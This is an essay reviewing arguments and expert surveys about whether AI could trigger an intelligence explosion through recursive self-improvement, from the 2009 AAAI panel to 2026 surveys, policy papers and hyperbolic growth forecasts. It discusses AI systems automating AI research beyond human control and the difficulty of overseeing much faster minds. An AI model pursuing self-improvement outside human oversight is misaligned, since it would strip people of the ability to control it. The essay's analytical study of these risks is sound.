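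The New York Times expected a full report before the end of 2009, but none seems to have appeared. The 2012 reprint of the interim report, in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, repeats the statement that the final report "has not yet been issued". AAAI's web page on the panel, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, has only the chairs' interim report, slides from a 2009 conference briefing and the newspaper article. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018), Grosz and Stone, who had both been members of the panel, directed readers to the same page for its findings.

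### Disappointing progress

Horvitz and Selman wanted scientists to share the reasons for their comfort, but gave almost none themselves. They came closest when they remarked that AI researchers openly called the field's progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given the hopes people had held over the years. The disappointment went back decades. In 1958, The New York Times reported that the Navy planned to build a "thinking machine" from a neural network, and forecast that the work would take about a year and cost about $100,000 (Markoff, 2016). After watching such forecasts fail for fifty years, researchers had good reason to doubt new ones.

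In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew on his own experience to argue that AI, though exciting, was very far from its ultimate goal. At the age of 12, he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person. He wrote a good user interface but got stuck on the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question and produce an intelligent answer. Later he programmed football-playing robots at Cornell, which taught him a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about the nature of intelligence.

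In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman recalls that in 2008 and 2009 the general feeling was that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings of danger came from outside the field, and the panel thought them alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years later, he says, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently, and progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

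Selman gives machine perception as the main cause. For decades researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning that depended on being given a description of the surroundings, but robots could not really see or hear. His example is the driverless car Stanley, which drove "blind" in 2005. Once systems could recognise images and speech, engineers could feed the results into the methods they already had, which made many of those methods more useful.

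The improvement came from deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. According to Selman, they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. He also mentions large engineering teams and commercial investment on a scale the field had never seen. Researchers had not predicted the advance, and many had moved away from neural networks.

This reason for scepticism is now out of date. Slow progress up to 2009 was evidence about the methods and hardware of the time, but it gave little indication of what an older method would do with a thousand times more computing power. A language model now provides roughly what Aaronson's missing subroutine was meant to do. Selman still listed common sense as an open problem. In his example, a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a machine must work out that "it" means the table.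 Current language models can usually answer questions of that kind.

Faster progress removes a reason for thinking that machines would never be able to do AI research, but that ability is only the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Faster progress does not by itself make an explosion more likely, because people made the advances that Selman describes.

Two members of the panel, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, were still sceptical in 2018. Both went on to lead parts of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that Horvitz designed after the panel. They wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". They argued that existing systems used specialised methods that took years to build for each application, and that people go wrong when they assume that a machine able to drive a car could also fold laundry. This was a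 fair account of most commercial AI at the time, but it became out of date within a few years, when companies began to use the same language model for programming, translation and many other tasks. The warning against generalising from one skill to another is still a good one.

### Ignorance of how minds work

The other main collection of sceptical writing from the period is a special report on the singularity in the June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine for electrical engineers. Glenn Zorpette, its editor, introduced the issue in *Waiting for the Rapture*, where he says that, with a few exceptions, he chose contributors who had not publicly taken a side. They included specialists in neuroscience, robotics, economics, nanotechnology and philosophy, so the AAAI panel did not necessarily share their reasons.

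One contributor was the science writer John Horgan, who had written a book on how the mind resists explanation. In Zorpette's summary, Horgan argued that believers in the singularity underestimate the brain's "awesome intricacy". Zorpette adds that Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi all thought science knew almost nothing about how the brain creates consciousness. The blog *Science Fiction Biology* (2008) described an article in the same issue in which Gerry Rubin, who directed a laboratory mapping the fruit fly's brain, called that work a 20-year problem. He guessed that solving it would take researchers a fifth of the way to understanding the human mind.

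In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, Michael Shermer argued that nobody knows how the brain produces conscious thoughts, "much less how to program a machine to do the same". Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, also said that we have little genuine knowledge of how the brain does its computing, and that talk of "brain-inspired" networks relies largely on intuition. But he did not rule out an intelligence explosion. In the same memo he asked what research would help people understand whether one could occur, and suggested that studies might either show the feared outcomes to be infeasible or help make them less likely.

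Shermer's inference also assumes that engineers must understand how a mind works before they can build a machine that does the same work. The success of deep learning is strong evidence against this assumption. Engineers choose a network's structure and training method, but training produces abilities that nobody programmed and that researchers often cannot explain. Our ignorance of the brain is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt machine intelligence than it once was.

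The argument still has force when applied to consciousness, which remains unexplained. It would also matter to anyone who hoped to live on as a computer copy of their own brain, the version of the singularity Zorpette mostly had in mind. An intelligence explosion requires neither consciousness nor brain copying. The neuroscientists did not rule out conscious machines either. Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, saw no reason why engineers could not reproduce consciousness, at least in theory.

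### Naive extrapolation

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt Technical University, accused believers in the singularity of sloppy reasoning and said they were not the first to spread "fanciful" technological prophecies. He denied that technological progress was speeding up. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from information technology and the contraceptive pill. Charts of productivity turn sharply upwards after about 1750, but he attributed that to the spread of capitalism and the division of labour, which he distinguished from technological progress.

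He also argued that even if progress had accelerated, it would be simple-minded to extend the curve into the future. Moore's law had held partly because chip makers adopted it as a target and spent enormous sums to meet it, and the same companies expected it to run into physical limits. Believers assumed that it would continue and expected the same exponential growth in biology, nanotechnology and the study of the mind, where no industry was working to a similar plan.

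Nordmann's best example is the speed at which people could send signals from their brains to a computer, which rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the method requires such intense concentration that it is much more tedious than talking, and that overcoming this would require knowing far more about how thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

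Extending the two measurements to 2020 strengthens his point. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would reach about 170 bits, or 22 letters, a minute. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits, or nearly 180,000 letters, a minute. Both forecasts fit the measurements equally well, so choosing between them requires some account of what is causing the growth and what might stop it.

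This criticism still holds, and it applies to any forecast based on the shape of a curve. But it addresses accelerating change, mostly Kurzweil's version of it. An intelligence explosion could happen even if Nordmann was right that his grandmother saw more change than he did.

Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, saw no reason at all to believe in the singularity when *IEEE Spectrum* asked ten scientists and technologists whether it would happen. He said that being able to picture a future is not evidence that it is likely, and recalled the domed cities and jet packs that people had promised in his childhood. He also denied that processing power would magically solve every problem. His first point is plainly right, but it doesn't answer Good's argument, because Good gave a mechanism as well as a picture of the future. His second point looks weaker than it did. Selman counted the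 success of neural networks as evidence for the "hardware hypothesis" of the roboticist Hans Moravec, since computing power and data had turned ideas from the 1980s into working systems. Those systems still depended on the ideas as well as the hardware.

### Decades, centuries or never

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, also told the magazine that he doubted the singularity would happen, at least for a long time. He pointed out that people have capable bodies as well as intellects. Like Bentley's demand that a system improve its own hardware, this point concerns how far machines could go without human help more than whether self-improvement could start. Moore's view was not Intel's settled position. In September 2009, HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) reported the company's technology chief as saying that machines could ultimately match human intelligence.

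Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, thought the singularity might happen one day but doubted it would come within a couple of centuries, because life and intelligence are more complex than its believers suppose. According to *Science Fiction Biology*, only three of the ten people the magazine asked expected it within 70 years: John Casti, who models complex systems, and the software entrepreneurs Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman.

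Aaronson gave the longest timescale. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would put human-level AI many more centuries or millennia away, though he allowed for surprises. He did not think the singularity was near, even if "near" meant before 2300. His main reason came from his own field, the theory of computation, where researchers can often state a problem perfectly clearly and still have no idea how to solve it. They learn to ask which easier question they would have to answer first. He thought many such questions were still open for human-level AI.

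Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. If you don't know how to build an AI, he argued, it will feel very hard, and it is easy to take that feeling for information about how long it will take. He said that heavier-than-air flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible both a century and five years before they were achieved.

Yudkowsky's argument is the stronger one, and Aaronson's own essay supports it. Aaronson writes there that even the greatest mathematicians could say nothing very useful about how far they were from solving an open problem. If so, nobody had grounds for a guess of centuries or millennia, and Aaronson's argument supports having no firm timescale. The same reasoning applies to anyone who was confident in 2008 that the singularity would arrive by 2045. Michael Vassar, another commenter, objected that he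 could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

Centuries now looks much too long an estimate for machines with broad abilities, and some of the sceptics have grown less sure of their dates. In a later article for *The Economist*, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter put machine consciousness at least decades away but asked readers not to hold him to that, "since the world is changing faster than I ever expected it to". An intelligence explosion is a further step, and neither side's dates for it have yet been properly tested. Aaronson's advice to look for the easier questions first is the part of the argument from timescale that survives. Whether AI speeds up AI research, and by how much, is easier to answer than when a singularity will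 come.

He also mentioned the Doomsday Argument, which holds that we should not expect to find ourselves among the first of all the people who will ever live. If the argument is sound, it casts doubt on a future with billions of good years ahead, but it has no bearing on whether machines can improve themselves. Vassar thought it might even be a reason to take dangerous new technologies more seriously.

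Aaronson also doubted that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Above a certain level of generality, any computer can simulate any other, though sometimes slowly. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would be very impressive, but in principle we could still follow what it did in slow motion. This argument weakens the strong version of Vinge's prediction horizon, but it should not reassure anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, because following events 10,000 times too slowly would not help people to control them.

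### Religious hope, and more urgent problems

Many critics in 2008 and 2009 compared belief in the singularity to religion. "Technologists are replacing religion," Horvitz told The New York Times, and he likened their ideas to the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. Zorpette's introduction centred on the comparison with religion. He wrote that people have always longed to escape death, and that believers in the singularity were predicting fabulous advances within a period "so conveniently short" that they themselves might live for ever.

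This argument explains why some people might want to believe the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is unlikely. Zorpette's version does give a reason to distrust forecasts by people who hope for immortality and predict it just within their own lifetimes, because the hope may have influenced the date. That suspicion doesn't apply to Good, whose argument had nothing to do with living for ever, or to the people who expected superintelligence and feared it.

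People's wishes can also lead them to doubt the singularity. Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008) quotes an interview in which Hofstadter said that a world with AI would be "too alien" for him and that he preferred one in which computers were still very stupid. It is better to judge both sides by their reasons, since dismissing believers because they are hopeful would mean dismissing Hofstadter because of his dread.

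Zorpette did not object in principle to intelligent machines. He called the brain a very powerful and very odd computer and thought engineers would eventually re-create its functions, including consciousness. He disagreed with the believers about when this would happen, and the religious comparison added only ridicule to his argument.

Sceptics also complained that the singularity distracted people from more urgent problems. The AAAI panel observed that the public and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the practical opportunities and difficulties of AI. Nordmann said societies needed to debate the many problems technology was already causing. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone to the Asilomar meeting thinking Kurzweil was "far off" in his predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out more about the vast amounts of personal data companies were collecting.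 Aaronson had no objection to a few people devoting their lives to the singularity, and thought everyone else had less need to because those few were doing so.

These arguments about priorities depend on an estimate of how likely an event is, so they cannot be used to show that it is unlikely. A remote possibility deserves less attention than a present harm unless it is bad enough, so someone who thought the chance of losing control of AI was one in ten would set different priorities from someone who thought it was one in a million. In 2009, no system was close to doing AI research, so it made sense to put most of the effort into privacy, crime and liability, though that judgement would have to change if the estimated likelihood did.

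### McAllester's dissent

The most striking disagreement came from inside the panel. McAllester, who chaired the group that dealt with the intelligence explosion, discussed it with Fortnow in July 2009, a few weeks before the interim report came out. He would not commit to a date, but he said that computers could outthink humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually.

McAllester expected two milestones. The first was what he called "operational sentience", the point at which people can easily converse with computers. He thought people would notice it when automated help systems became genuinely helpful, and that computers would later be fun to talk to. The other was an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer improves itself and the improved version does the same. He expected the chain reaction to come before full human ability, because he thought computers would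 need it to do everything people can do.

Fortnow disagreed because he believed that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond what any possible computer can do. He wrote that people "are more than Turing machines". If he was right, Chalmers's equivalence premise would be false and the argument would fail. But he gave no reason for the belief, and several readers asked him, without success, to state it more precisely.

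McAllester's first milestone arrived before any self-sustaining loop, as he expected. This counts in his favour as a forecaster, but it is not evidence that the second will follow, because a machine can converse well without being able to design a better machine. The couple of decades in his forecast will end around 2029.

### How much the panel's agreement is worth

A panel like this can show what well-informed people think their own methods can do. If any laboratory had been close to recursive self-improvement in February 2009, some of these 25 researchers would probably have heard about it, so their lack of alarm was good evidence that it was not imminent. They had also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and most evidently did not find it convincing.

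For longer periods, their agreement is much weaker evidence. Horvitz and Selman published no vote or probabilities, and did not say over what period the radical outcomes were thought unlikely. "Overall" scepticism could therefore mean that 24 members disagreed with McAllester or that the division was much closer. The other members might have given the event a 20% chance within a century or practically none. Without a date, events can't confirm or refute the panel's judgement, and the absence of an intelligence explosion by 2026 is compatible with both McAllester's view and his colleagues'.

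The members' agreement was also weaker evidence than 25 independent opinions would have been. They had discussed the subject with one another for months and had all learned from the same disappointing decades, so one wrong assumption could mislead most of them at once. Experts are usually good judges of the methods they work with but can misjudge methods they have abandoned, and the assumption that failed concerned neural networks, which many researchers had given up.

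In his comment on the 2012 reprint, the computer scientist Itamar Arel wrote that the interim report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might well come fairly soon, and named deep learning as a promising example of brain-inspired work. He was right about deep learning when most of the field was only beginning to notice it. But nobody could have known in advance whether to believe him or the panel, which turned out to be partly wrong, so neither provides a method of forecasting.

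Some of these weaknesses are easy to correct. AAAI set up another presidential panel on the future of the field in 2024, and its 24 members published a full report on 17 topics. They also drew on feedback from the wider research community, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). When many researchers are asked separately about a defined event and a stated date, readers can see how far they disagree and check their answers later.

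## Surveys and statements of experts since 2009

Most surveys of AI researchers cover when machines will match people. Judging the claim of an intelligence explosion requires knowing what researchers expect to happen after that. Someone might expect human-level AI by 2035 followed by decades of ordinary progress, or human-level AI in 2090 and superintelligence a month later. A few surveys since 2012 have covered the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and the answers have changed much less than the predicted dates for human-level AI.

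### After human-level AI

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013. They received 170 replies from four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), people at a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist at some point. Respondents then estimated the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, according to the results page on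 the PT-AI website.

The 75% depends heavily on who replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 came from the AGI conference, where one might expect optimism about early arrival, and only 29 from the most-cited list. The median for thirty years was 90% in the AGI group and 50% among the most-cited researchers. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Müller (2025) reproduce their letter telling the most-cited researchers that the results would reflect the field's views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", but 71 of the 100 did not reply.

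AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, has since run a larger series of surveys among people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 people, 21% of those invited, replied in 2016. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the answers are comparable. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

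In one question, respondents rated how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. According to this argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 12% put the chance that the argument is correct above 80%, another 17% called it likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. The median only just falls in the "about even" band, since half the respondents gave the argument a chance of 40% or less.

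*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls the results "remarkably stable"; the median answer fell in the same band in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Only 299 people answered this question in 2023, because AI Impacts divided its questions among the respondents. The table gives the median answers to the other questions about what follows human-level AI.

| Survey | Event | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years |
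|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all replies | Superintelligence | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | Superintelligence | 5% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Dramatically faster technological progress worldwide | 20% | 80% |

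Half the respondents in 2016 doubted the explosion argument, yet the median chance given to dramatically faster progress within thirty years was 80%. The most likely explanation is the argument's five-year limit. Many researchers seem to have expected machines to speed up technology a great deal, but not that quickly. Respondents could also have rejected the argument because they doubted the tenfold figure or thought rising difficulty would cancel the gains, but a single rating doesn't show which reason they had.

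### Asking researchers about the loop itself

Interviews can bring out the reasons for experts' views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, which then develops better AI even faster, until the process sustains itself without human intervention. They asked the researchers "Do you expect this dynamic?" and whether they were sceptical of any part of it.

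Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews researchers also gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, and in 11 they discussed limited computing power as a constraint.

Much of the disagreement concerned research judgement. Fifteen participants distinguished between running experiments and coming up with ideas worth testing, and they often expected the second to be harder to automate. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional idea in advance. A researcher at an AI company thought that once a model could evaluate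 its own answers, human time would no longer hold progress back. These two views imply that AI systems will fail at different things, so they can be tested.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics' views varied more and several saw major obstacles. Participants offered four explanations for the difference. People inside the companies had watched predicted obstacles disappear, and one said that the old objections "just turned out to be false". Academics who raise the subject risk being taken for crackpots. Convinced researchers tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. All four are plausible, but 25 interviews can't show how much each contributes.

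The figure of two in 25 should also not be read as an estimate of how many AI researchers dismiss the idea, because most participants had already thought about the subject. Field and colleagues looked for people who disagreed with one another. They found seven by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight through workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through contacts and recommendations. One participant doubted that most AI researchers think about the subject at all. The analysis also had few checks, since the first author coded the themes alone and used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

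In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, how much AI progress would accelerate and how society would change if evaluations of AI systems produced certain hypothetical results. Two people may disagree about an intelligence explosion because they expect different capabilities, or because they expect different consequences from the same capabilities. Conditional questions isolate the second kind of disagreement, which more evaluations alone won't settle. Because the study had only 18 participants, its design is more useful than any average of their answers.

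### Signed statements, and who signs them

One group on AAAI's 2009 panel dealt specifically with the intelligence explosion. AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research covered 17 topics, so it is not a second judgment on the question the 2009 panel considered.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) argues that preparing for an intelligence explosion should be an urgent priority for governments. It defines an explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the sceptical 2009 panel.

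They are more confident about automation than about the explosion. They write that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it, but only that this *could* cause an explosion, on evidence they call preliminary and sometimes mixed. They discuss diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. They say they have no direct evidence either way about the slow processes. They say the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it. In a note, they say that defining the start of an explosion precisely is "tricky" and needs more work. Some members of the 2009 panel had also asked for a better definition.

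Four of the 22 authors work for companies with a large stake in AI. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark works at Anthropic, Anton Korinek divides his time between Anthropic and the University of Virginia, and Horvitz is at Microsoft. Some of the paper's evidence on automation comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports about themselves, and Clark co-wrote one of those reports. A company gains if investors believe its product will soon be able to improve itself. Several other authors work at organisations concerned with AI policy or risk, which attract more attention and funding when people take the danger seriously.

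But the recommendations by Chan and colleagues would be inconvenient for the companies. They want policymakers to consider mandatory reporting on how far AI has automated research, independent evaluation before companies use new systems internally, and limits on how far capabilities can rise in a given period. This weakens the suspicion that the paper is only promotion but does not remove it, since large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. The joint paper also shows only that 22 people, however eminent, agreed to its wording, not how many others would have refused.

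Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a more obvious interest. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He called for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. As head of Anthropic, he can see records that outsiders can't, but he also decides which of them to publish. A company loses less by calling for everyone to slow down than by slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a similar criticism. In SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he says that companies exaggerate how much of the difficulty is coordination, and that they could simply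 stop. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of 12 current and former company employees in a series of filmed interviews, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

It seems right to trust company researchers about what their systems do, but to check their forecasts against independent measurements. Academics have incentives too. A professor told Field and colleagues that in universities, people who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough about it.

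### How wording and selection change the answer

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives the survey's findings on dates, risks and the pace of development. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave a 50% chance that it would be possible to automate every *occupation* by 2098, which is 56 years later, though the two sound like the same event.

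An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 56-year difference is hard to defend. The definitions differ somewhat, and AI Impacts does not claim to know the full explanation. The gap was wider in the 2023 survey, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A journalist could use the 2024 answers to report either that experts expect human-level AI within 20 years or that they don't expect it until nearly the end of the century. The questions about what happens after human-level AI have the same weakness, because respondents who picture different machines will give different answers.

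The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects specific forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public and later checks them. One question concerned a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030. The institute first reported the result as a 23% probability that this scenario would occur, then corrected its report after a reader objected. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match to actual progress. An expert could answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario, or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first expert thinks it impossible that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, while the second gives that a 23% chance.

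Definitions matter just as much in questions about self-improvement. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, reports that 26.2% thought recursive self-improvement already existed. The survey described it as a system contributing to a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Respondents who focused on "contributing" could reasonably say this happens now, because AI has been helping people build AI for years, while those who focused on "little human intervention" could reasonably say it doesn't. Many of the 26.2% may therefore agree about the facts with respondents who answered no.

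Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. Researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply than those who dismiss the subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey after headlines reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report taking significant steps to reduce bias and test for it, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method as more robust than critics suppose. Such tests are useful, but they can compare people who answered with those who didn't only on known characteristics, such as where they work, and not on the opinions in question.

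AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where it collected researchers' addresses. Field and colleagues found company researchers more inclined than academics to see a clear path to automated research. If that difference holds generally, the survey is biased towards scepticism on this question. Including more company researchers would add better information about current systems, but also more people with a financial interest in the answer.

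### Experts have been moving their dates forward

In 2016, the median respondent to AI Impacts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024, the date had moved 19 years earlier, to 2042, which was 18 years away. Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the date moved from 2059 to 2047. Judged by researchers' later estimates, their earlier ones were much too late.

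This does not prove that the newer date is right, or that it is still too late, because the machines haven't arrived and nobody can score these forecasts yet. But a median that can fall by 12 years in about a year was never well supported. Even the 2024 answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its approved code, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026, after the respondents had answered.

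Experts still make more cautious forecasts than the people selling AI. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects considerably less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* makes the same contrast in its title. Experts have a record of predicting slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to consider the companies' forecasts but doesn't show that their dates are right.

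### Less dismissal, as much disagreement

Few researchers who answer questions about recursive self-improvement now seem to dismiss it outright. In the Cybernews survey, 2.9% said that AI systems would never improve themselves recursively, 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years, and 21.4% thought it might happen within two. The sample is small, and a news outlet chose it, but the result agrees with the interviews, where two of 25 rejected the premise.

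It is hard to say how much less experts dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion now than in 2009, because that year's panel published no vote. AI Impacts has the only long series of surveys on the explosion argument. Its median answer didn't change between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI became 14 years earlier. The clearest change is in what prominent researchers will say in public. In 2009 a group on the panel wanted to reassure the public, while today some of the best-known people in the field, including one of the panel's chairs, ask governments to prepare.

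AI researchers are divided. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, respondents were asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic; 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power was 10%, because people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. Answers about the intelligence explosion argument in 2016 ranged from "quite likely" to "quite unlikely", with at least a tenth of respondents in every band. The median was still in the middle band in 2023.

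## Growth curves and dated predictions

Experts disagree about the intelligence explosion partly because they picture different machines, none of which exist yet. Growth curves seem to avoid that problem because scholars have rough figures for world population and output going back thousands of years. Growth has sped up over most of that time. Forecasters have fitted a curve to the past, extended it, and taken the point where its values become impossible as the date of a real upheaval. The most famous of these dates was 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

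### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity *N* that grows exponentially has a constant proportional growth rate *r*, so d*N*/d*t* = *rN* and *N* always takes the same time to double. It can become enormous, but it remains finite on every date.

In hyperbolic growth, the relative growth rate rises with size. In the simplest case it is proportional to *N*, so the equation becomes d*N*/d*t* = *N*²/*C*, where *C* is a constant. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, makes this easier to understand by following 1/*N* instead of *N*. Each year, 1/*N* falls by the same amount, 1/*C*, so it must reach zero on some date *t*<sub>s</sub>, when *N* becomes infinite. The solution is *N* = *C*/(*t*<sub>s</sub> − *t*).

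Suppose a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so that it grows at 1% a year when it stands at 100 and at 2% when it reaches 200. It reaches 200 after 50 years, 400 after 75 and 800 after 87½. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity becomes infinite after 100 years. Exponential growth at a steady 1% would bring it to about 165 after 50 years and 270 after 100. After 50 years the two curves differ by only about a fifth, which is easy to miss in rough data.

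If the rate rises as *N*<sup>*B*</sup>, any value of *B* above zero makes *N* infinite at a finite date, so the rate doesn't have to rise in exact proportion to size. Requiring *B* to be above zero is the same condition as requiring φ to be above 1 in Sandberg's equation.

### Doomsday in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* that fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. When animals are crowded, they compete for food and their population growth slows. But people can communicate and cooperate, so the researchers supposed that a larger human population would be better at overcoming nature and would grow faster.

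*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) restates their constants, which give this formula:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)<sup>0.99</sup>

The date had a margin of error of about five and a half years either way. Yakovenko explains that the exact day, 13 November, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. The researchers wanted to show that growth could not go on in the same way, and nobody expected the population to become infinite. They called for birth control that would keep families to little more than two children.

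Their published growth constant, 5.5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, doesn't agree with their other numbers, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) repeats it. With an exponent of 0.99, that constant would make the numerator 139 billion instead of 179 billion. They seem to have calculated it as if the exponent were exactly 1. The table uses the formula above because it matches the 1960 population to within about 7%, which was also the typical error of the whole fit.

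| Middle of | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2023 | 53.8 | 8.1 | 29% |

For about thirty years, the formula's population figures were too low. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), the formula did better in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and population fell behind it only from about 1993.

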